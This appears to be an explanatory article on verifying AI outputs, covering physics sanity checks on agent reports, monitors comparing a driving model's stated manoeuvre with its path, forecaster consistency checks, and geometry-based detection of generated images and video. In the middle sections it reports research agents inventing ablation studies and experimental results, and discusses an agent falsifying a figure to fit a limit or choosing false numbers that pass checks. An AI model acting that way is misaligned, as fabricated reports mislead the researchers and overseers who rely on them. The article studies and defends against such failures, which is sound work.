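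The check can't show which number is wrong. The water would warm by 80 degrees if the heater ran for 168 seconds, if its power were 5.6 kW, or if there were only 0.36 kg of water. It also can't confirm that a report is true. Because some heat always escapes, a rise of 20 degrees is physically possible, so an agent could invent that figure and still pass the check.

A tester can catch an invented figure of 20 degrees only by comparing it with a record, such as the thermometer's log, or with the agent's other claims, such as that the water went from room temperature to boiling.

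### Units and limiting cases

Physicists have two quick checks for formulas. One is dimensional analysis, which checks that the units match. The time needed to heat water is

t = mcΔT / P,

where m is the mass, c is the energy needed per kilogram and degree, ΔT is the rise in temperature and P is the power. Joules divided by joules per second gives seconds, as it should. An agent that multiplies by P by mistake gets joules squared per second, which can't be a time. But a formula with a stray factor of two still has the right units.

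The other check is to push one quantity to an extreme where the answer is already known. Suppose the water starts at room temperature and loses heat at a rate k for every degree it warms. Its temperature rise after time t is

ΔT = (P/k)(1 − e^(−kt/mc)).

As k shrinks to zero, this becomes Pt/mc, the result without heat loss. If an agent writes 2kt where it should write kt, the units are still right, and the formula still gives the correct temperature after a long time. But as k shrinks to zero, it gives twice the temperature rise the heater can produce.

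*Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026) points out that checking units involves almost no choice, while a badly chosen limit can give a correct result that reveals little. In its example, an object falls through air with drag proportional to its speed. If gravity is infinitely strong, the object's final speed is infinite, which is plausible but hardly tests the formula. Students often choose limits like this, and an agent that picks its own checks could do the same.

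Some AI systems and benchmarks already use these checks. *AI Buckingham* (2026) describes an agent system that searches data for scaling laws. Before the search starts, a language model compares the dimensions it has assigned to each quantity with reference records, and can revise its assignments up to twice. *PhySense* (2025) includes prompts that tell models to use dimensional analysis and limiting cases. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) uses a language model to grade engineering solutions and penalize impossible values, such as a negative mass or a heat engine efficiency that exceeds the theoretical maximum. There seems to be little evidence yet on how many wrong answers these checks catch.

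*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) warns that such checks reduce undetected errors but can't eliminate them. It also notes that the agent usually runs the checks itself, so a reader who doesn't trust the agent's answer has the same reason to distrust its checks.

### Experiments that never happened

Physical checks do little to catch many of the results that AI research agents fabricate, because much of their research is about software, where an invented accuracy of 84% violates no physical law.

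*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports that when an AI reviewer complained that a paper had too few ablation studies, the writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up. Ablation studies remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes. The reviewer couldn't reliably detect the invented studies, because only the experiment's result files could show that they didn't exist. Explicitly telling the agent not to invent data stopped it only when it also received enough real results to write about.

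Other studies have found the same problem. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three frontier agents in 13 areas of computer science and found that they routinely failed to carry out and report experiments faithfully. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that the developers of the benchmark MLR-Bench found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases they inspected. Another study traced most of 114 integrity failures to work the agents never did or to numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

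Comparing reports with the record can catch false results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers read the agents' raw output and code and found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented results. The agent in charge, which was instructed to double-check the subagents' work, had caught all five before the final draft. Five cases are too few to show how reliable this checking is, but the agent in charge had an advantage over the reviewer in the ablation example because it could look beyond the finished text.

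### A driving model's stated manoeuvre and its planned path

A model's explanation of an action can be checked against the action itself. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) did this in *Drive the Thoughts* for Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA. From camera images, Alpamayo produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds and a short piece of reasoning, such as a decision to change lanes because the traffic ahead is slow. The team collected 150 pairs of reasoning and path in a simulator that reconstructs real drives, and labelled them by hand.

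The first check was whether the reasoning described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. A third of the explanations failed, mostly because they got the scene wrong, for example by citing a car ahead that was really in the next lane. In 26 of the 100 cases that passed, the planned path didn't match the stated manoeuvre.

Comparing a stated plan with a path is hard to automate because a path is only a list of positions. In one case, Alpamayo's stated plan was to nudge left around a trash bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of where the car was pointing. The path still matched the plan, because the road curved right and the car moved from 0.96 metres right of its lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

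Yu and colleagues tested monitors with and without this information about the lane. Most of the monitors used an AI model as the judge, while the simplest used fixed rules to match phrases in the reasoning to types of movement. A monitor's F1 score combines the share of mismatches it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 |
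|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, path only | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, path and lane | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, path and lane | 23 | 16 | 0.71 |
| Jev 1.14, path and lane | 23 | 22 | 0.65 |

The small Qwen model did better with lane information than Opus did without it. Speed is also a problem, because the car makes a new plan ten times a second. Jev, which outputs only probabilities, takes about a tenth of a second to judge each plan. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another judge in the study, takes almost four seconds.

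By the human labels, mismatched plans were unsafe more often, at 7 of 26 (27%) compared with 2 of the 74 matched plans (3%). If matching were unrelated to safety, a difference at least this large would occur in only about one in a thousand samples. The labels are less certain than these figures suggest, because one person labelled most of the pairs, and a labeller who has just noticed a mismatch may be quicker to call a path unsafe.

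Even so, checking for mismatches can warn of danger but is not a full safety test. The best monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe plans but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. It can't be expected to catch a dangerous manoeuvre that the reasoning describes correctly. The monitors also rely on people to remove bad explanations first. Yu and colleagues removed 50 pairs, of which eight had unsafe plans, a higher rate than the nine in the 100 they kept.

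### Answers that nobody can grade

Sometimes there is no record to check, because the event hasn't happened yet or because the model is better at the task than any person. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed comparing the model's answers with one another. The tester looks for questions x₁, x₂, … that are related in a way P, such that the true answers must be related in a way Q. The model f should then satisfy

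P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

For example, a team has to get through the group stage to win the World Cup. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, a tester can tell that at least one of those forecasts is wrong without knowing which.

Fluri and colleagues tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change either side's chances, so Leela's rating should stay the same. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and its rating changed by more than 0.5 in about 180 of 200,000 such positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but lowered the chance to 0% once Black had made that move. A beginner who doesn't know the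 right move can still see that one of those estimates must be wrong. The team found up to nine times as many large inconsistencies when they searched for them as when they sampled positions at random.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten rules of probability and measured violations in terms of money. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, and will buy a ticket that pays $1 at those odds. Someone who sells the forecaster both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, whoever wins. The team's actual measure uses a market with logarithmic payoffs, in which errors near certainty cost more. For an event x and its opposite ¬x, with forecasts F, the guaranteed profit is

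V = −2 log( √(F(x)(1 − F(¬x))) + √((1 − F(x))F(¬x)) ).

Forecasts of 50% and 60% score 0.01, while forecasts of 89% and 1% score 0.057, although each pair's total is ten points away from 100%.

This matters most for long-range forecasts. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 sets of linked questions about events up to 2028, so anyone can compare forecasters now. They tested whether consistency indicates accuracy by using questions whose answers were already known. The most informative rule was that the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, must equal the chance of both. Violations of this rule correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Part of the link may be that better models are both more consistent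 and more accurate.

A forecaster can also easily be consistent without being accurate. One that answers 50% to everything satisfies several of the rules. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one rule, the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate or satisfy the other rules.

### Making forecasts consistent

Current forecasters still break these rules. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) asked a GPT-5.1-based forecaster that could search the news separate questions about related events, then tried several ways to remove the contradictions in the answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a negative change is an improvement.

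| Method | Brier score | Probabilities that should add up to 100% but don't | Probabilities in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained to reconcile forecasts | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent set of numbers | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The untrained model removed every measured contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain after studying weather maps, and a 50% chance of no rain after a search that found nothing. The nearest forecasts that add up to 100% are 60% and 40%. If it rains, the squared error of the well-researched forecast rises from 0.09 to 0.16. The trained model also receives the reasoning behind each forecast, so it can give more weight to the one with better evidence. Without that reasoning,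 it improved accuracy by 2.7% instead of 9.3%.

The results probably also depend on whether the tester asks related questions together or separately. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two simple rules, one of which is that bitcoin can't be more likely to exceed $220,000 than $200,000. But the models appear to have forecast all the outcomes of an event together, which makes it easy to put the probabilities in order. Asking about each outcome separately is a harder test of whether the forecasts come from one coherent view of the world.

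### Solving a problem and showing the motion

Ignorance of physics is becoming a less likely explanation for a false report. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web access and 46 without. An agent that can solve these problems can easily work out how fast a heater warms water.

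The study also shows why a contradiction shouldn't automatically count against the AI. Several of Astra's answers first looked wrong because they disagreed with the experts' solutions, but when the experts checked, they found the errors in their own work.

Calculating correctly is different from predicting what a scene will look like. *PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested both answers and generated videos on the same physical setups. In one task, weights hang from a lever. On average, 22 vision-language models correctly answered 48% of four-option questions about the lever. Seven video generators showed the right final state in 35% of videos, about the rate expected from guessing among left, right and balanced.

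Mak and colleagues describe this as a gap between "knowing" and "generating", but the evidence for it is weak. Different models answered the questions and made the videos, so the result doesn't show that any model knew the right answer and showed the wrong one in a video. The prompts may also have been unclear. A sample prompt describes pillars that support the lever and doesn't mention their removal, so a lever that stays level is a reasonable response. Alpamayo is better evidence that words and motion can disagree, because the same model produced both, and they didn't match in about a quarter of the pairs with sound reasoning.

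### Errors, confabulations and lies

Suppose the log shows that the heater in the first example ran for 180 seconds, not the 60 in the agent's report. That would supply 360 kJ, enough to warm the water by 80 degrees with a little heat lost. The agent may have misread 180 as 60, which is an error. It may have made up a plausible number without opening the log, which is a confabulation, as when a robot's world model shows a grasp that never happened. Or it may have read 180 and written 60 because its instructions set a limit of one minute, which is a lie. The energy check can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the numbers in the report, which are 215 kJ short in all three. The cases differ in what the agent had read and why it wrote 60.

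A record of which files the agent opened would help show whether it misread the log, since it can't have misread a log it never opened. The tester can also repeat the task many times without the one-minute limit. If the agent is misreading the log, the errors should continue, and the reported times should be too long about as often as too short. If the false times appear only when there is a limit, the limit is influencing the reports.

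Even that wouldn't prove intent to deceive. When a reviewer asked for studies, the writing agent in *Jr. AI Scientist* invented them. It may have learned to produce whatever is requested without tracking whether the result is true. *Beyond fabrication* also notes that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, even when it has no incentive to deceive. A mismatch between Alpamayo's explanation and its path is therefore poor evidence of deception.

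Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could help detect lies, assuming it is easier to stay consistent when telling the truth. This seems reasonable if the tester asks about many details separately, such as the start time, the energy used and the final temperature. But an agent that can calculate what the heater could do can also choose false numbers that pass, such as a rise of 25 degrees in 60 seconds. Physical checks are therefore better at catching careless falsehoods than deliberate ones. To catch deliberate ones, the tester needs a record that the agent can't alter.

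## Geometry tests and fabricated images and video

People often use photographs and videos as records of what happened, but anyone can now generate them. A camera forms its picture by fixed geometric rules, which a fabricated picture may break. A tester can sometimes find the error with a ruler, without knowing which program made the picture.

### Lines that must meet

Suppose a point is X metres to the right of a camera, Y metres above it and Z metres in front. In the picture it appears at

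(fX/Z, fY/Z),

where f is the camera's focal length, measured in pixels.

A straight line from that point in the direction (a, b, c) reaches (X + sa, Y + sb, Z + sc) after s steps. As s grows, the position in the picture approaches (fa/c, fb/c). This limit doesn't depend on the starting point, so all parallel lines in that direction have the same vanishing point. If c is zero, the lines don't recede from the camera, and they stay parallel in the picture.

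One can test a picture of a tiled floor by extending the parallel edges of the tiles and checking whether they meet at a single point. The test needs at least three lines, because two nearly always cross somewhere. Hany Farid (2022) adds, in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, that the vanishing points of all lines on one plane, or on parallel planes, lie on a single straight line. For level surfaces that line is the horizon. The parallel edges of a level kitchen counter must therefore meet on the horizon that the floor tiles define, even if the counter isn't aligned with the tiles.

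Shadows follow a similar rule. Light travels in a straight line from a lamp past the corner of a box to the corner's shadow. A camera keeps straight lines straight, so the lamp, the corner and its shadow also line up in the picture. The tester draws a line from each shadow point through the point that casts it, and all the lines should meet at the lamp's position in the picture, which may be outside the frame. This works for both the sun and a desk lamp, and on uneven ground. If the light is behind the camera, the lines meet in the opposite direction, beyond the shadows. The rule assumes one main light source.

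In a flat mirror, the line from each point to its reflection is perpendicular to the glass. These lines are parallel in the scene, so they too must share a vanishing point.

### Four points on a line

Perspective changes distances and even ratios of distances, but it preserves the cross-ratio of four points on a straight line. For points A, B, C and D in order, the cross-ratio is

(AC × BD) / (BC × AD).

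A point at position t along the line appears in the picture at x = (pt + q)/(rt + u), where p, q, r and u depend on the camera and the line. The distance between two points in the picture is then

xᵢ − xⱼ = (pu − qr)(tᵢ − tⱼ) / ((rtᵢ + u)(rtⱼ + u)).

Each point appears once in the top half of the cross-ratio and once in the bottom half, so the extra factors cancel.

For example, four fence posts might stand a metre apart in a row one metre to the right of the camera, at distances of 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres. Their true cross-ratio is (2 × 2)/(1 × 3) = 1.33. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, the posts appear 600, 400, 300 and 240 pixels from the centre of the image, and their cross-ratio there is also (300 × 160)/(100 × 360) = 1.33. A generator might instead draw each gap half as wide as the last, with posts at 600, 400, 300 and 250 pixels. That looks like perspective, but the cross-ratio is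 1.29.

The last post is only ten pixels out of place, so the tester has to measure carefully. They also have to know the true spacing of the posts, or have a second picture of them to compare with the first.

### One scene behind every frame

A video from a moving camera allows a much stricter test, provided the scene stays still. Suppose the third post, four metres away, appears at 300 pixels. The camera slides half a metre to the right, and the post moves to 150. A shift of 150 pixels means the post is 1,200 × 0.5/150 = 4 metres away. If the camera slides another half metre, the post should appear at 0. If it appears at 40, no stationary fence could produce all three frames.

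The tester usually doesn't know how the camera moved, but software can estimate the camera's movement and the points' 3D positions together. A hundred points tracked through ten frames give 2,000 coordinates to fit with only about 350 unknowns, so a made-up scene is unlikely to fit by accident. The software then projects the reconstructed points back into each frame, and their distance from the tracked points is the reprojection error.

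Errors can build up too slowly to show between neighbouring frames. *MBench* (2026) therefore compares frames that are far apart in the video but have similar camera positions. *RoboWorM* (2026) applies the same idea to robot world models that predict several camera views by projecting the points seen by one camera into the others.

### Kitchens, cubes and garden spheres

Farid tested these rules on DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator. In 25 generated kitchens, the edges of the floor tiles met at their vanishing points to within a few pixels, but the edges of the counters weren't consistent with the tiles. In all 25 pictures of three cubes on a sunny pavement, the shadows were inconsistent with a single light source, although most looked plausible. In 22 of 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur and its reflection, the reflection obviously didn't match the scene.

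*Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (Farid, 2022), a companion study, measured light from the shading on spheres. Software can use the brightness of a sphere's surface to estimate nine numbers that describe how much light reaches it from different directions. For single spheres in gardens, the typical lighting in 50 generated pictures was close to that in 50 photographs (R² of 0.80). In ten generated pictures with several spheres, the lighting on one sphere predicted the lighting on another less well, with R² values between 0.54 and 0.69. Farid didn't repeat the second test on photographs, so measurement error could explain some of the mismatch.

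DALL·E 2 rendered parts of a scene well but was poor at making distant parts consistent with each other. Farid expected that larger models might learn full perspective in time.

### Classifiers that see only lines and shadows

Drawing lines by hand is too slow for thousands of pictures. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) trained three classifiers on geometric information extracted from pictures rather than on the pictures themselves. One receives only the straight lines that software finds, another the outlines of objects and their shadows, and the third a map of the estimated perspective at each pixel.

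The team first trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels, then kept the pictures that it couldn't classify. The line classifier had an AUC of 0.82 on indoor pictures where the pixel classifier was no better than guessing. (AUC is the chance that a random fake gets a higher "fake" score than a random real picture, so guessing gives 0.5.) The perspective classifier reached 0.84 on outdoor pictures. All three were trained on pictures from one generator, Kandinsky 3, but they also worked on pictures from DALL·E 3, Adobe Firefly and others.

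This is good evidence that generated pictures had unusual geometry, but it isn't a direct test of the rules, because none of the classifiers checks whether lines meet. Each learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which could include the height of the horizon or how cluttered a room is. Sarkar and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by testing on recent photographs from other sources, and maps of what influenced the classifiers often highlighted real errors.

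However, classifiers trained on Kandinsky's pictures did poorly on pictures from another generator, DeepFloyd. Training on DeepFloyd's pictures fixed that, but the new classifiers then did poorly on other generators' pictures. Each classifier had learned at least some features specific to one generator.

### Geometry in current video

*Quantitative Video World Model Evaluation for Geometric-Consistency* (Wu, Pi and colleagues, 2026) tests videos against explicit rules. An object of height H at distance Z appears h = fH/Z pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, so h × Z should stay constant as a rigid object moves towards or away from the camera. The software estimates h and Z from the video. It also checks that distances between points on an object stay fixed and that the object doesn't jerk or reverse suddenly. The motion check is weaker than the geometric ones because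 a real ball can reverse suddenly when it hits a wall.

The comparison used 15 real clips and 28 from each of six generators. Size error is the typical change in the logarithm of h × Z, so an error of 0.07 means that h × Z typically changes by about 7%.

| Source | Overall error | Size error | Clips that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage | 0.12 | 0.07 | 86.7% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 89.3% |
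| CogVideoX-3 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 85.7% |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 50.0% |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 67.9% |
| Sora | 0.83 | 1.68 | 70.4% |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.88 | 1.85 | 57.1% |

A few extreme clips produce the largest averages. HunyuanVideo's size error was 5.38 on clips where something partly hides the object, which would mean the object's size was wrong by a factor of more than 200. More probably, the object vanished in some clips or the software lost track of it. The order of the last four generators is uncertain because their margins of error overlap widely.

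The average error still separates real footage from every generator's output, but it doesn't help someone judge a single clip. Two of the 15 real clips and three of Seedance's 28 failed by the study's own pass mark, so a failed test would be almost no evidence of whether a clip came from Seedance or a camera.

The multi-view test can fail in the same way. In *Reference-Free Assessment of Physical Consistency in World Model-based Video Generation* (2026), one AI-edited clip had a lower reprojection error (0.143) than the natural video it came from (0.187), so no threshold on that score could accept the original and reject the edit.

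Some geometric detectors also depend on information that a tester won't have. *Grab-3D* (2025) uses vanishing points to detect generated video, but it takes the camera settings for each generated clip from a matching real one, which isn't available for a suspicious clip from the internet.

### What "physics-driven" detectors measure

Several detectors of generated video use motion and cite physical laws. Evaluating each one requires knowing whether a real video could ever break the relation it measures and whether a fake video must break it.

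Zhang, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Driven Spatiotemporal Modeling for AI-Generated Video Detection*, base their method, NSG-VD, on a conservation law:

∂p/∂t + ∇·(pv) = 0.

In this equation, p is the probability of a picture, and v describes how that probability shifts over time. In fluid mechanics, p would be density, and the equation would mean that no fluid appears or disappears. But the team acknowledges that the equation holds for any probability that changes over time, so a generated video in which a cup vanishes doesn't violate it.

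The detector then computes

g = s / (s·Δx/Δt + λ),

where Δx is the change from one frame to the next, Δt is the time between them and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The term s comes from an image diffusion model and points in the direction that would make the frame more typical. A trained network compares these values with those of 100 real videos and flags the clip if they are too different. It therefore measures how unusual a clip is, and the conservation law serves only as inspiration for the formula.

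It did work well on the generators of its time. After training on fakes from one generator, Pika, it caught 88% of fakes from ten others, with an accuracy of 91%. Half of the test clips were real, so it must have wrongly flagged about 5% of them. After training on fakes from SEINE, it caught 97% but wrongly flagged about 25% of real clips. Accuracy also fell to 78% when the 100 real videos came from a different collection than the real test clips, so it partly detects where a clip came from.

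*D3* (2025) starts from Newtonian mechanics and measures how the change between frames itself changes, much like acceleration. It needs no training on fakes. But Newton's laws allow any acceleration if the force is large enough, so no value of this measure is impossible in a real video. *MotionPhys* (He, Tan and colleagues, 2026) follows points along longer paths, because generated motion tends to look right over a few frames and go wrong over a complete action. The paper reports that its detector works on several datasets and on videos from different generators. It too learns typical differences in motion, and doesn't calculate whether a path obeys a physical law.

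### New generators and reposted clips

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, tested seven detectors on footage of wars, disasters and similar events. They gave the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips to nine recent generators, which produced about 16,000 fakes. On earlier public tests, the detectors had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.99. On the new clips, their average AUC was between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator.

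D3's average AUC was 0.54 on open generators and 0.35 on closed ones. The 0.35 means it usually rated the real clip as more suspicious than the fake. A true measure of broken physical laws shouldn't do that, because real events can't break them. ReStraV, which measures how sharply a video's internal representation changes direction, fell from 0.99 to about 0.55 on the closed generators.

Reposting makes detection harder because social media platforms compress each upload again. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) put real and fake videos through up to 30 rounds of simulated reposting. WaveRep, a detector that looks for fine patterns left by generators, had an AUC of 0.93 before compression and about 0.5 after five rounds. D3 stayed near 0.69 throughout. Of 18 detectors tested on 10,000 processed clips, none caught more than 15% of fakes at a threshold that wrongly flags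 1% of real clips. D3 caught 1.3%, close to the 1% expected from guessing.

A single round of compression is a much easier test. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports that its detector kept an average AUC above 0.92 after one re-encoding. That result may be weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a clip that has passed through several messaging apps.

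File formats can also mislead a detector during training. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports that in some early image collections, the real pictures were PNG files and the generated ones were JPEGs, so detectors reached high accuracy by learning to tell the formats apart. The same study found that mismatched video formats had little effect on most of the networks it tested, but it still converted all its clips to one format.

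Checks on vanishing points and shadows depend on where edges are, so they should survive compression better than checks on fine pixel patterns. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 20 rounds of compression removed the fine patterns but kept the outline of the main object. None of these studies, however, measured how well the line constructions survive compression.

### Why most flagged clips can be real

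Even an accurate test can give mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 clips are fake, and a test flags 90% of fakes and 5% of real clips. It flags 90 fakes and 495 real clips, so only about 15% of the flagged clips (90 of 585) are fake.

NSG-VD's rates are close to these when it is trained on Pika. When it is trained on SEINE, only about 4% of the clips it flags would be fake. WaveRep caught 14% of the reposted fakes at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At those rates, about 12% of the clips it flags would be fake, and it would miss 86 of the 100 fakes.

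If 1% of clips are fake, a test that catches 90% of fakes can wrongly flag only about one real clip in a thousand if 90% of its flags are to be correct. A test that catches as many fakes but wrongly flags 5% of real clips is much more useful to a fact-checker who receives only suspicious clips than to someone screening all clips. If half of the suspicious clips are fake, about 95% of those the test flags will be fake.

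A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If 1% of clips are fake and two such tests each have the rates in the example, a clip that fails both has a 77% chance of being fake. But tests often make the same mistakes. Sarkar and colleagues found that their line and perspective classifiers tended to flag the same pictures, while the shadow classifier added more new information.

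### Innocent causes of a failed test

Many genuine pictures break a geometric rule, or seem to:

- A wide-angle lens bends straight lines, so the edges of a real floor may not meet at one point.
- Old buildings aren't square, and a counter may slope.
- A second lamp or a bright window adds another set of shadows.
- Zooming changes f during a clip, so h × Z changes even though the object doesn't.
- Many phone cameras record each frame line by line, which makes fast objects lean.
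- Panoramas and image stabilisation warp the picture.

Camera effects such as autofocus hunting and sensor noise can also make learned detectors flag real videos as fake. Liu and colleagues found that D3's false-alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher on real videos with these effects than on ordinary ones.

Ordinary cropping and resizing keep straight lines straight, so they don't affect the rules for vanishing points, shadows or cross-ratios. Other edits can affect them. If a newspaper blurs a face or a tourist removes a stranger from a holiday photo, a test may correctly find that someone altered the picture, even though the event was real.

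Other people can check a failed construction in ways they can't check a neural network detector's score of, say, 0.93. They can redraw the lines, ask whether the lens explains the mismatch, and look for a second lamp.

### Fabrications that pass

Film studios have long been able to make pictures with perfect perspective and shadows, because ordinary computer graphics calculates both from a three-dimensional model. Geometry tests can't detect a good rendering, a staged event, or a real photograph of a flood captioned with the wrong year.

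Generators can also be trained to follow geometric rules. *Epipolar Geometry Improves Video Generation Models* (2025) trained a video generator to respect the geometry that links different camera views, and the share of its videos that people judged consistent in three dimensions rose from 54% to 72%. As with other physical rewards, passing a geometry test is weaker evidence once developers train on it. For still pictures, *ControlVP* (2025) corrects the vanishing points of buildings in images that have already been generated, so a forger could fix these errors without a better generator.

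Passing a geometry test is therefore becoming weaker evidence that a picture is real. A clear failure is still useful evidence of fabrication if the tester can rule out the innocent causes, but fewer fakes will clearly fail.

### Provenance records

A provenance record documents where a picture came from. A camera can compute a short code from the image file and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file hasn't changed since the camera signed it. Editing software can add its own signed entry for each change.

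A geometric test needs only the picture, but it can never confirm that the picture is genuine. A valid signature can directly support a picture's authenticity, however good generators become, but a missing signature is very weak evidence of fabrication. Most cameras don't sign their pictures, and when a platform compresses an upload, the file changes and no longer matches its original signature. Treating every unsigned clip as suspicious would therefore flag nearly all real footage.

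Developers can also mark generated videos. Liu and colleagues suggest building a signature into the noise a generator starts from, so that removing the signature would ruin the picture. This would help detect fakes that leave no other trace, but only if the generator's developer cooperates, and it wouldn't cover models that people modify themselves.

A camera's signature also doesn't prove that the scene in front of the lens was real. Someone could point a signing camera at a screen that shows a fake. The signature would be valid, and a tester would still have to look for the edges of the screen and check the shadows.
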